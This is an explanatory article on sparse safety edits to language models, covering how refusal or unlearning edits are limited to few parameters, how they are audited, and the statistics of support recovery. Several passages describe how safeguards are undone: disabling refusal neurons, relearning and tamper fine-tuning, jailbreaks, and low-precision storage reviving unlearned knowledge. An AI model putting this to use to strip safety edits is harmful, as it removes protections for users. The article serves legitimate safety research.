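# Sparse safety edits: are they more precise, easier to audit and harder to undo?

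## What a sparse safety edit is, and the three claims made for it

A safety edit is a change to a trained AI model's parameters meant to make the model behave more safely. The aim may be to make the model refuse harmful requests, or to remove dangerous knowledge or an unwanted behaviour. A sparse safety edit changes only a small share of the parameters. Researchers who favour sparse edits expect them to damage the model's other abilities less, to be easier to inspect, and to be harder for an adversary to undo.

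### Parameters, neurons and heads

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 7,615,487,488 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. As the model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each position and multiplies that list by one weight matrix after another. Each entry in a matrix sets how strongly one number in the incoming list affects one number in the outgoing list.

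Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the two working parts of a layer. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position in the text to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately, and it often retrieves facts. An MLP has two main weight matrices with neurons between them. Each neuron's activation depends on one row of the first matrix, and its effect passes through one column of the second. Editing a single neuron can therefore mean changing several thousand parameters.

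Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can be supervised, where the model learns to copy good answers, or use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Developers use both methods to teach refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests.

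Unlearning has a more ambitious aim, which *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes as removing the influence of specified data while preserving the model's behaviour on everything else. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain that information, whereas successful unlearning would remove it.

### An edit as a difference

Put all of a model's parameters in one long list, θ. The edit is then the new list minus the old one:

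Δ = θ(new) − θ(old)

This is the weight difference. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls it a task vector when fine-tuning on some task has produced it. The support of the edit is the set of positions where Δ is not zero. Xiao, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Leave it to the Specialist*, store a sparse edit as two short lists, one of positions and one of the amounts to add there, with a fixed budget for how long the lists may be. To compare edits across models, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use a score:

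update sparsity = 1 − (nonzero entries in Δ) / (parameters in the model)

A score of 0.99 means that the edit left 99% of the parameters unchanged. It does not mean that the edited model is sparse, because the model still uses those parameters.

The number of parameters that count as changed depends on how small a difference the measurement can detect. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Models commonly compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a step of reinforcement learning gave about 99% of parameters a nonzero update, yet about 99% of them looked the same in bfloat16 afterwards. They also cite earlier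 work in which the sparsity vanished when training was done entirely in 32-bit numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives rounding a smaller role, arguing that it amplifies the observed sparsity but that reinforcement learning already favours some weights over others. These details matter a good deal when someone reports that ordinary training turned out to be sparse, but not much when an editor freezes 99% of the parameters on purpose.

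### Sparse, low-rank, small and local

Sparsity is one of several ways to limit an edit, and it is easy to confuse with the others.

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-one change to this matrix is built from one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each. The change to each entry is the matching number in the column times the matching number in the row. These 8,192 numbers determine the whole edit, but all 16.8 million entries change unless some of the numbers are zero. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular, lightweight form of fine-tuning, works this way. It replaces a matrix W with W + AB, where A is tall and thin, B is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r is the maximum rank of the change.

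Morris and colleagues took the idea to an extreme by training just 13 numbers, shared across the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 numbers describe the edit completely, but fixed matrices spread their effect across the model, so an edit with a very short description can still change very many weights.

An edit can also be sparse and have high rank. Changing every entry on the diagonal of the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and nothing else, alters only 0.02% of its entries (4,096 of them), yet the edit has the highest rank that a matrix of this size allows. Similar updates occur in real training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of parameters had not changed. In the four models whose updates they checked for rank, the average rank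 was above 99% of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged.

Even a 1% edit of a 7-billion-parameter model alters 70 million parameters, and a person looking at one per second without sleeping would need more than two years to see them all. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a far sparser edit, made by weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and rewrites another network's parameters directly, without gradient training. The edit changed 131,072 of 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%, and raised the edited model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This was not a safety edit, but it shows that changing a tiny share of a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour.

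A sparse edit can also be large. The usual measure of size is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. When Chen and colleagues set 3% of the MLP weights in a 1-billion-parameter model to zero, the model moved about 111. Four gradient-based unlearning methods, which did not pick out individual weights in this way, moved the same model by less than 1. Many tiny changes can add up to a smaller distance than a few large ones. An editing method can also limit the size of changes directly. One of the comparison methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) caps how far any single weight may move but not how many weights move.

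Finally, an edit may be local, meaning that it stays within one layer. The same work introduced ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that ROME applies a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, by default in layer 6 of the model GPT-J. That edit is local and low-rank, but it can change every weight in that matrix.

An edit can also combine these limits. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) transfers refusal from English to languages with less training data. It changes only the weights of "safety neurons", which it identifies as important for safe behaviour, and makes the change low-rank. If such an edit does well, its sparsity is only one possible reason.

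### A sparse edit is not a concentrated mechanism

The number of parameters an edit changes is different from the number of components a behaviour depends on in the finished model. A behaviour that depends on few components has a concentrated mechanism. Ordinary dense training can also produce one, since fine-tuning may change billions of parameters slightly and still leave refusal dependent on a small group of neurons. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that a line of work on direct weight editing is based on the hypothesis that safety behaviour is located in identifiable subsets of parameters. Experiments that test this hypothesis by switching components off are discussed later.

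An update can also be sparse without being confined to a few components. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed few parameters, but those changes were spread almost evenly over the layers and over nearly all the weight matrices.

The distinction matters because the two properties can conflict. A concentrated mechanism gives an editor a clear target, but it also gives an attacker one, since disabling a few neurons might be enough to remove the safeguard. Finding a concentrated mechanism also does not prove that it is the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that a single direction in a model's activations may increase or decrease refusal without capturing every way the model represents refusal.

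### The three claims as comparisons

Testing whether sparse edits are better requires a baseline. The natural one is a matched dense edit, which has the same goal, data and strength but no limit on how many parameters may change.

Specificity is how far an edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves everything else alone. The claim is that when a sparse edit and a matched dense edit produce the same rate of refusal, or the same amount of forgetting, the sparse one reduces general ability less and causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. The reasoning is that an edit cannot damage the parameters it leaves frozen. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, argue along these lines for editing only the attention heads and neurons that govern a behaviour. At equal performance on other tasks, their edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety. Steering adds a fixed vector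 to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sparsity.

Auditability is the hope that a person can read the weight difference and work out what the edit does. If so, reviewers who receive a sparse edit should predict its effects, including any hidden side effects, more accurately or with less work than reviewers who receive the dense one. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) reports that AI agents repaired a flaw in a physics model with edits of between 142 and about 10,000 parameters, and describes these edits as small enough to inspect. But the same prompt gave edits whose remaining error differed by up to a factor of three, and size was a poor guide to quality, since a 142-parameter edit did nearly as well as one with 10,122.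 Being able to inspect every changed number helps, but it doesn't explain why those numbers work.

Robustness is the claim that the effect of a sparse edit survives more pressure than that of a matched dense edit. Chen and colleagues suggest this might be true because training can change a weight only if the training text activates that weight's input. If an edit changes weights that respond to the forgotten material and little else, further training on unrelated text will leave the edit mostly intact. They add that the argument is weaker when the attacker trains on the forgotten material, because that activates those inputs again.

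Matching for strength is especially important here. Chen and colleagues added random noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-parameter model, and its score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 0.583 to 0.562. Further training did not raise the score, so the noise looked like a very durable edit, but it had removed almost no knowledge for the training to restore.

Comparing a sparse edit with a matched dense edit shows whether limiting which parameters change helps. Testing whether the chosen parameters were the right ones requires a comparison with a random selection of the same size. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran both comparisons in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using edits to facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Edits to the MLP layers that look up facts were the most robust to rephrased questions and relearning. Several other methods, which choose where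 to edit by tracing each component's effect on the model's output, often did no better than editing the whole model. The edits could cover whole layers, so the result is stronger evidence about location than about sparsity.

### The rival hypothesis

A sparse edit that seems to work may change little because it removes little of the dangerous ability. The ability may stay in the parameters as residual capability, with the edit only stopping the model from showing it.

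The idea goes back to work on fine-tuning in general. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper", and a few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the hidden capability back. Dense edits can be wrappers too, but the finding complicates the case that sparse edits are specific, because a thin cover over an intact ability would also leave the rest of the model undisturbed. Low collateral damage is therefore consistent with both removing an ability and covering it, and the way to tell which happened is to test how easily the ability returns.

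Refusal training isn't meant to erase anything, so some residual capability is expected. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared refusal training with unlearning on a set of facts. Models trained to decline questions about the facts recovered them almost fully within a few steps of further training on similarly worded text. Unlearned models also recovered the facts, but less fully. The rival hypothesis is therefore a serious objection to an edit presented as unlearning, but more of a known limitation for one presented only as refusal.

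### What "robust" can mean

The pressures on an edit differ mainly in what the attacker can access. An attacker who uses hostile prompts, often called jailbreaks, only writes text and doesn't change the parameters. An attacker who disables components needs access to the weights, to find the neurons or heads that refusal depends on and set them to zero. Further fine-tuning doesn't require an attacker. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose can remove its safety wrapper by accident.

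Relearning is the recovery of unlearned knowledge through brief further training. Chen and colleagues run it by training on only the material the model was supposed to keep, only the material it was supposed to forget, or both. *DETER* (2026) uses the term "tamper resistance" for how well unlearning survives when an adversary fine-tunes a downloaded model directly on the forbidden subject.

Success against one of these pressures is weak evidence of success against the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own method, which it tested only against relearning. It leaves open whether the method withstands jailbreaks or storing the model's weights at lower precision. People routinely lower the precision to save memory, and doing so can revive knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

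## How an edit is limited to a few parameters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight, so an editor who wants a sparse edit has to impose a limit. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe the limit as a mask M, which has a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each one that may not:

θ(new) = θ(old) + M Δθ

The number of ones in the mask is a fixed share p of all the parameters. The editor wants the mask and the changes that together give the lowest loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Finding the best mask is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. Choosing which ten of just 100 parameters may change gives about 17 trillion possible masks.

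Practical methods are approximate. An editor can penalise changes, keep only the largest ones after each training step, choose the parameters in advance, or make a dense edit and trim it afterwards.

### Penalising changes

A penalty increases the training loss as parameters move away from their old values, and its shape determines whether the edit is sparse. An L2 penalty grows with the square of each change, so very small changes add almost nothing to the loss and nearly every parameter moves a little. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to the absolute size of each change, so a parameter keeps its old value unless moving it reduces the rest of the loss faster than the penalty grows. An elastic net combines the two penalties.

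Sun and colleagues' Steer2Edit applies an elastic net to whole attention heads and neurons. It calculates the edit from a formula, without training.

The method starts with two sets of a model's responses. For a safety edit, one set contains refusals of harmful requests and the other contains helpful answers to harmless ones. Sun and colleagues average the model's activations over each set and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a steering vector, v, which points from typical helpful answers towards typical refusals. They compute one v for the attention part of each layer and another for the MLP part.

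Each head or neuron has a matrix W that turns an incoming list of numbers h into an output Wh. Steer2Edit gives each of these components a rank-one change:

ΔW = λ u kᵀ

Here u is the direction in which the edit pushes the output, k determines which inputs trigger the push, and λ is its strength.

The method finds u first. Sun and colleagues require the edit to move the output only along v. A rank-one edit always moves the output along u, so u must be v scaled to length 1.

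They then choose k so that the edit acts most strongly on inputs where the component already matters for refusal. The quantity vᵀWh measures how far the component pushes towards refusal on input h. If k points along Wᵀv, the edit's effect is proportional to this quantity on every input. They therefore set k to Wᵀv, again scaled to length 1.

The strength λ depends on the component's average contribution. Let μ be the average input to the component. Its score is

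g = cos(v, Wμ)

The cosine is 1 when the average output points in the same direction as v, 0 when it is perpendicular and −1 when it points the opposite way. A component with a positive score therefore usually pushes towards refusal, and one with a negative score usually pushes against it. The cosine ignores the size of the output, which varies greatly between layers. When Sun and colleagues used a score that included the size, layers with large outputs dominated the edit, and a combined measure (success at the target behaviour multiplied by general ability) fell from 0.427 to 0.039.

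Finally, the method chooses all the strengths together by maximising

Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ [ α Σ |λᵢ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ λᵢ² ]

The first sum rewards strengthening components with positive scores and weakening those with negative scores. The remaining terms are the elastic net, which penalizes edits. The number ρ sets the overall strength of this penalty, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets how much of it comes from the L1 part.

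No term involves two different components, so each strength has its own small problem to solve. For a positive λ, the slope of the objective is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ. Setting the slope to zero gives λ = (g − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)), which is positive only if g is greater than ρα. Negative scores work the same way with the signs reversed. If the score lies between −ρα and ρα, the best strength is exactly zero. A single formula covers all three cases:

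λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

This rule is called soft thresholding. It subtracts a threshold from the size of every score and drops any component with nothing left. Suppose that ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so that ρα and ρ(1 − α) both equal 0.1. Four components would then receive these strengths:

| Score g | Size of score minus 0.1 | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
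| −0.25 | 0.15 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | below zero | 0 |

The second component has 40% of the first one's score but gets only 10% of its strength.

Raising α makes the edit sparser, but not necessarily smaller. With ρ still at 0.2 and α raised to 0.8, the strengths become 3.5, 0, −2.25 and 0. Fewer components change, but those that do change by more. Raising ρ instead shrinks every strength.

A penalty does not guarantee a sparse edit, because the editor sets the penalty's strength rather than the number of components edited. Sun and colleagues tried 125 combinations of settings, discarded any that broke the model on 20 simple prompts, and searched more finely around the promising ones. For safety edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, they narrowed α to between 0.70 and 0.90, and the best edit mainly changed a few attention heads in later layers. For edits that shorten the reasoning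 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they narrowed α to between 0.05 and 0.20, and the best edit changed many MLP neurons.

Even the sparse version limits only the number of components edited, which is a looser limit than one on the number of parameters. One attention head in Llama-2-7B writes its output through a matrix of 4,096 by 128 numbers, and a rank-one change can alter all 524,288 of them. The formula also scores each component separately in the unedited model, so the scores don't reflect how editing an early head changes the inputs to later layers.

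### Keeping only the largest changes

Hard thresholding lets the editor set the number of changed parameters, k, directly. The procedure takes an ordinary training step on all the parameters and ranks them by how far they have moved from their original values. It keeps the k largest changes, resets every other parameter to its original value, and repeats. The edit therefore changes at most k parameters, however long training lasts.

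Soft thresholding shrinks the changes it keeps, which hard thresholding leaves at full size. Sun and colleagues tried a hard cut-off in Steer2Edit that selected the same number of components as the elastic net. Across six models, the hard cut-off averaged 0.271 on the combined measure, compared with 0.427 for the elastic net. It did slightly better on one, a mathematics model, but the overall gap suggests that how strongly each component is edited matters as well as which components are chosen.

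A hard cut-off can also make the selection unstable. Fu and colleagues give an example with two parameters, only one of which may change. If the parameters score 0.99 and 1, the procedure picks the second. If noise changes the scores to 1 and 0.99, it picks the first, although the scores have barely changed. Fu and colleagues argue that frequent switches like this make training unstable and harm the final result. Their method replaces the loss with a simpler approximation, for which they can calculate the best set of parameters directly.

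Hard thresholding also favours parameters that enter the chosen set early. A parameter outside the set starts each step from its original value, so it can enter only if a single step moves it further than the smallest change already in the set. A parameter that would have helped through many small steps in the same direction may never enter. The theory of support recovery gives conditions under which hard thresholding can still find the right set.

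### Choosing the parameters in advance

A mask fixed before training avoids this switching. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, write the training step as

θ ← θ − γ (c ⊙ gradient)

where γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and c is the mask. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the matching entry of the mask. Wherever the mask has a 0, the parameter keeps exactly its old value. The drawback is that training cannot correct a poor choice of mask.

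Some masks use no data. An editor can train parameters chosen at random, only the largest weights, or only the biases (constants that a layer adds to its output). Fu and colleagues point out that such rules ignore the task. An importance score, by contrast, uses examples of the task to estimate which parameters matter for it.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, designed a score of this kind for safety. They give the model harmful prompts and collect its answers. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, estimates the probability that each answer is safe. The average of these probabilities is the first model's safety value, S. They then calculate the gradient of S, which shows how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower S.

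That calculation is difficult because a language model writes by picking one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a discrete pick has no gradient. Qi and colleagues replace each pick with a weighted blend of tokens that stays close to the original choice. The judge uses a different vocabulary from the language model, so they use a table of matching tokens to convert the blend.

They then multiply each gradient by σ, a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight is likely to move:

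score(θᵢ) = | σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ |

The reasoning is that the effect of a small change to a weight is roughly the slope times the size of the change. An older score uses the gradient alone, which assumes that all weights will move by the same amount. Another multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, which assumes that large weights will move further. Suppose one weight has a slope of 0.5 and a σ of 0.01, and another has a slope of 0.3 and a σ of 0.03. Multiplying slope by σ gives scores of 0.005 and 0.009, so the second weight ranks higher despite its gentler slope.

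Qi and colleagues do not specify which group of weights σ describes. They compute it from a single copy of the model, where each weight has only one value and so no spread, which means σ must describe a group of weights, perhaps a whole matrix. If all the weights in a matrix share one σ, it affects how matrices rank against each other, but the gradient alone determines the order of weights within each matrix.

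The last step is to rank the scores across the whole model and select the top 1%. Sorting tens of billions of scores at once would take too much memory. Qi and colleagues therefore estimate a deliberately low cut-off from a small sample of each layer's scores, discard the scores below it layer by layer, and sort only the rest.

The method makes an unsafe model safer by training the 1% of parameters selected by score on examples of safe answers and freezing the rest. With one set of training examples, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against the base version of Llama3-8B from 62.5% to 19.1%. Training every parameter did only slightly better, reducing it to 17.6%, while training a random 1% reduced it only to 55.6%.

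The same score can also show which weights to leave alone. When Qi and colleagues taught new tasks to models that were already safe, they trained only the 10% of parameters with the lowest scores. Iurada and colleagues also train the least sensitive parameters, but their score measures how much a parameter affects the model's output in general, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives an answer. When they deleted the 10% of parameters least sensitive on one task, performance on other tasks barely fell. An editor may therefore be able to find these parameters without data from every task the edit might disturb.

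A precise safety edit would ideally use weights that affect safety and little else. A high safety score alone doesn't guarantee this, because a small change to such a weight has a large effect on safety but may also affect other behavior. Low general sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee it either, because changing such a weight has little effect on anything, including safety.

Both scores rely on gradients at the starting point, which become less accurate as the weights change. The estimates are also noisy, so Iurada and colleagues refine their mask over several rounds before training. A mask that suits one kind of training may fail with another. *The Path Not Taken* tested masks that select the weights most closely tied to a matrix's dominant directions, which work well in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, they gave the worst results of the masks tested, while training with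 a mask of small weights away from those directions closely followed the dense run.

Masks and penalties are closely related, since freezing a weight is like putting an infinite penalty on changing it. Fu and colleagues use this link to study overfitting. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss on a training example changes, on average, when that example is left out of training. The limit falls as the share of trainable parameters falls, but going from 50% to 1% can at most roughly halve it, and going from 1% to 0.1% barely changes it. A very small mask may also leave too few trainable parameters to learn the task. The result is about how well a model generalises from its training examples, so it doesn't show that sparse edits preserve a model's other abilities.

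### Trimming a dense edit

An editor can also train without any limit and trim the edit afterwards. The simplest way is to keep the largest entries in the weight difference, set the others to zero and add the result to the original model. This takes only one training run and lets the editor choose the exact number of changes. But the kept changes were trained together with the discarded ones, so they may not work as well alone.

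The size of a weight's change can be a poor guide to whether to keep it. Suppose an edit changes a million weights by 0.001 each and another thousand by 0.01 each. Keeping the thousand largest changes preserves about 9% of the edit's squared L2 length. If the behaviour depends on the combined effect of the small changes, trimming them removes most of the behaviour.

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2023), an early study of this question, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues asked where in a fine-tuned model a newly learned skill resides. They searched for a small set of parameters whose fine-tuned values, when copied into the original model, preserved most of the skill. Mukherjee and colleagues place the study in a line of research that identified task-specific subnetworks, which are subsets of a model's parameters that matter for a particular task.

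Other methods choose at random which changes to undo. Mixout, which Fu and colleagues include in their review, resets a random portion of the fine-tuned parameters to their original values. Iurada and colleagues mention a related approach that drops random entries of the weight difference and rescales the rest to compensate for the loss of overall strength. An editor who drops half of the entries, for example, would double those that remain.

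Another option, which takes more compute, is to use the finished edit only to find a mask and then train again from the start. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with two reinforcement learning methods, a category in which they include some methods that train on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. After a full run, they noted which parameters had changed, returned to the original model and repeated the training with only those parameters free to move. The second model did as well as the first or better on every test they reported. Between 90% and 94% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The looser match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the learning rate was at most 0.0000005 for the language models and training moved the weights very little anyway. The test scores are better evidence that the frozen parameters didn't need to change.

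### Sparse updates without a limit

The masks in that experiment came from runs with no sparsity limit. As shown earlier, reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged even when it is allowed to change all of them. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the training and how much from rounding.

The measured share of unchanged weights depends on what counts as a change. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered their tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, the share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but in a third it fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%. *The Path Not Taken* argues that any fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the number. It counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By that measure, reinforcement learning left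 between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on text much like its own output, so it may need to change little. They found that supervised training on selected answers from the model itself left 91% of the weights unchanged. A preference-training method that usually gives sparse updates left only 7% to 8% unchanged when the data was unlike the model's own output. They also estimated that about 72% of the weights were never updated in one run.

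That last figure may instead reflect rounding. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a new value. Miahi and Belilovsky give 0.000003 as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. If each step moves the weight by about that much, the stored value changes only after around 20 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up.

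This also helps explain why some reports give much higher figures than others. Miahi and Belilovsky found their 99% for a single step, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives a similar figure for the updates sent from the program that trains a model to the program that generates its answers. Over a whole training run, many more weights cross a rounding boundary.

*The Path Not Taken* tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that most weights receive no update. But rounding doesn't explain why some weights change visibly and others don't. Five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that either run in a pair changed were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The paper attributes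 this overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers small updates towards certain weights.

In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, learning rates above about 0.000005 made reinforcement learning unstable, which is another reason the steps are so small. At the rates that work in practice, rounding hides most updates. The evidence suggests that most of the "unchanged" weights did receive updates, but ones too small to show after rounding. The retraining experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that many of those hidden updates contributed little to performance.

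This kind of sparsity is much weaker than a mask's. The reinforcement learning runs in *The Path Not Taken* changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, while Qi and colleagues trained 1%. In the reinforcement learning runs, nobody selected weights for their role in safety, and which weights changed depended partly on the starting model.

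## When the selected parameters are the ones that matter

A selection method always returns some set of parameters, even if it is the wrong one. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this problem, set up so that a correct set exists. Their results show what must be true before a selection can be trusted.

### Support recovery in a linear model

Suppose that a measurement y could depend on any of p features, but only s of them have an effect. The linear model for n such measurements is

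y = Xb + noise

Each row of X holds the feature values for one measurement, and b lists the weight of each feature. Most entries of b are zero, and support recovery means finding exactly which are nonzero. Mohamed, Malgouyres and colleagues (2023), in *Straight-Through meets Sparse Recovery*, point out that this is harder than estimating b closely. An estimate can be close to b and predict y well while giving small weights to features that have no effect.

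The lasso is a standard method for this problem. It uses the L1 penalty from the previous section, choosing the b that minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y − Xb)² + λ Σ |b|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out when the lasso finds the right support.

It needs enough measurements. If the features are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the threshold is about

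n = 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

As the problem grows, the chance of success approaches 1 above this threshold and 0 below it. Finding 10 true features among 10,000 takes about 195 measurements. Adding irrelevant features raises the number of measurements needed only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of how many irrelevant features there are.

The nonzero entries of b must also be large enough. The lasso shrinks every entry and noise disturbs it, so a small one can be estimated as zero. Mohamed and colleagues note that guarantees of support recovery always assume a minimum size for the true nonzero entries. These guarantees also assume that b is truly sparse, not just dominated by a few large entries.

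The remaining requirement is about correlation. Zhao and Yu, who also analysed the lasso in 2006, called it the irrepresentable condition. To test an irrelevant feature, we find the weights that best predict it from the true features, flip the sign of each weight whose true feature has a negative entry in b, and add the weights up. The absolute value of this sum is the test value, which must be below 1 for every irrelevant feature. If it is above 1 for any of them, the lasso fails even without noise.

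### A decoy that beats the true features

A case with three features shows how this failure happens. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let y = x₁ + x₂ exactly. A third feature, the decoy, also has variance 1. It has no effect on y, but its correlation with each true feature is r. The best prediction of the decoy from the true features gives each a weight of r, so the test value is 2r. Recovery can succeed at a correlation of 0.4, where the test value is 0.8, but fails at 0.6, where it is 1.2.

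To see why, suppose the lasso leaves the decoy out. It then shrinks both true weights from 1 to 1 − λ, which leaves an error of λ(x₁ + x₂). The decoy is correlated with this error, so giving it a little weight reduces the error term at a rate of 2rλ, while the penalty grows at a rate of λ. The decoy therefore stays out only if 2r is at most 1.

With unlimited data, the lasso gives these weights to x₁, x₂ and the decoy:

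| Penalty λ | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0, 0, 0.40 |

The bottom right entry is the most worrying for sparse editing. The strongest penalty gives the sparsest answer, which contains only the decoy. The decoy resembles both true features, so it tracks y better than either does alone. More data would not help, since the example has no noise to average away.

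The test value also depends on whether x₁ and x₂ raise or lower y. If x₁ raised y and x₂ lowered it by the same amount, the decoy's two correlations would cancel and the test value would be 0.

### A recovery theorem for small neural networks

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, proved what they believe is the first result of this kind for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their network has two layers of weights and a single output:

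y = Σ vⱼ max(0, x · uⱼ)

Here uⱼ lists the input weights of neuron j, and vⱼ is the weight on its output. The theorem assumes that a planted network, one with mostly zero weights, generated every y from random Gaussian inputs x. The task is to find the planted weights from the inputs and outputs alone.

The difficulty is that a neuron switches on or off depending on the weights being sought. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci deal with this using activation patterns. A neuron's activation pattern has a 1 for each training example that switches it on and a 0 for each that doesn't. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's output is linear in its weights. They therefore list every pattern a sparse neuron could produce and give each pattern its own block of columns in a large matrix A. The problem becomes y = Aw, where w holds the planted weights in the blocks with the right patterns and zeros everywhere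 else. This model is linear again, so iterative hard thresholding, the keep-the-largest procedure from the previous section, can search for w.

The proof relies on two conditions on the activation patterns. Every pattern must contain at least a fixed share of ones, so each neuron responds to a reasonable part of the data. Any two patterns must also differ on at least a fixed share of the examples. Otherwise two neurons could be near-duplicates, and the algorithm could pick one in place of the other, much as the lasso can pick a decoy in place of the true features. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci show that both conditions are likely to hold for certain kinds of planted network, such as those with output weights of 1 or −1 and limits on the number of nonzero weights per neuron.

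Under these conditions the algorithm's weights approach the planted ones. However, the algorithm has to keep at least 32 times as many entries as the planted network has, even in the best case, so recovering 100 planted weights would take a budget of 3,200 or more. The surplus entries shrink towards zero as the algorithm runs, but at any given step it can have nonzero weights in far more positions than the planted network does.

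### What changes in a large language model

A safety edit has no planted answer, so the editor starts with only a description of the desired behaviour, usually a set of prompts and good responses. Many different edits could produce that behaviour. Some may be sparse and others dense, and two sparse edits may have no parameters in common. The recovery theorems show how to find the true support when there is one, but they do not show that an edit to a language model has one. Without a true support, whether the method selected the right parameters is not yet a well-defined question.

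The other assumptions are also doubtful. A language model has attention heads, dozens of layers and many outputs, and its inputs are text, not Gaussian noise. The theorem by Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci also concerns a network whose weights are mostly zero, which is not true of a language model after a sparse edit.

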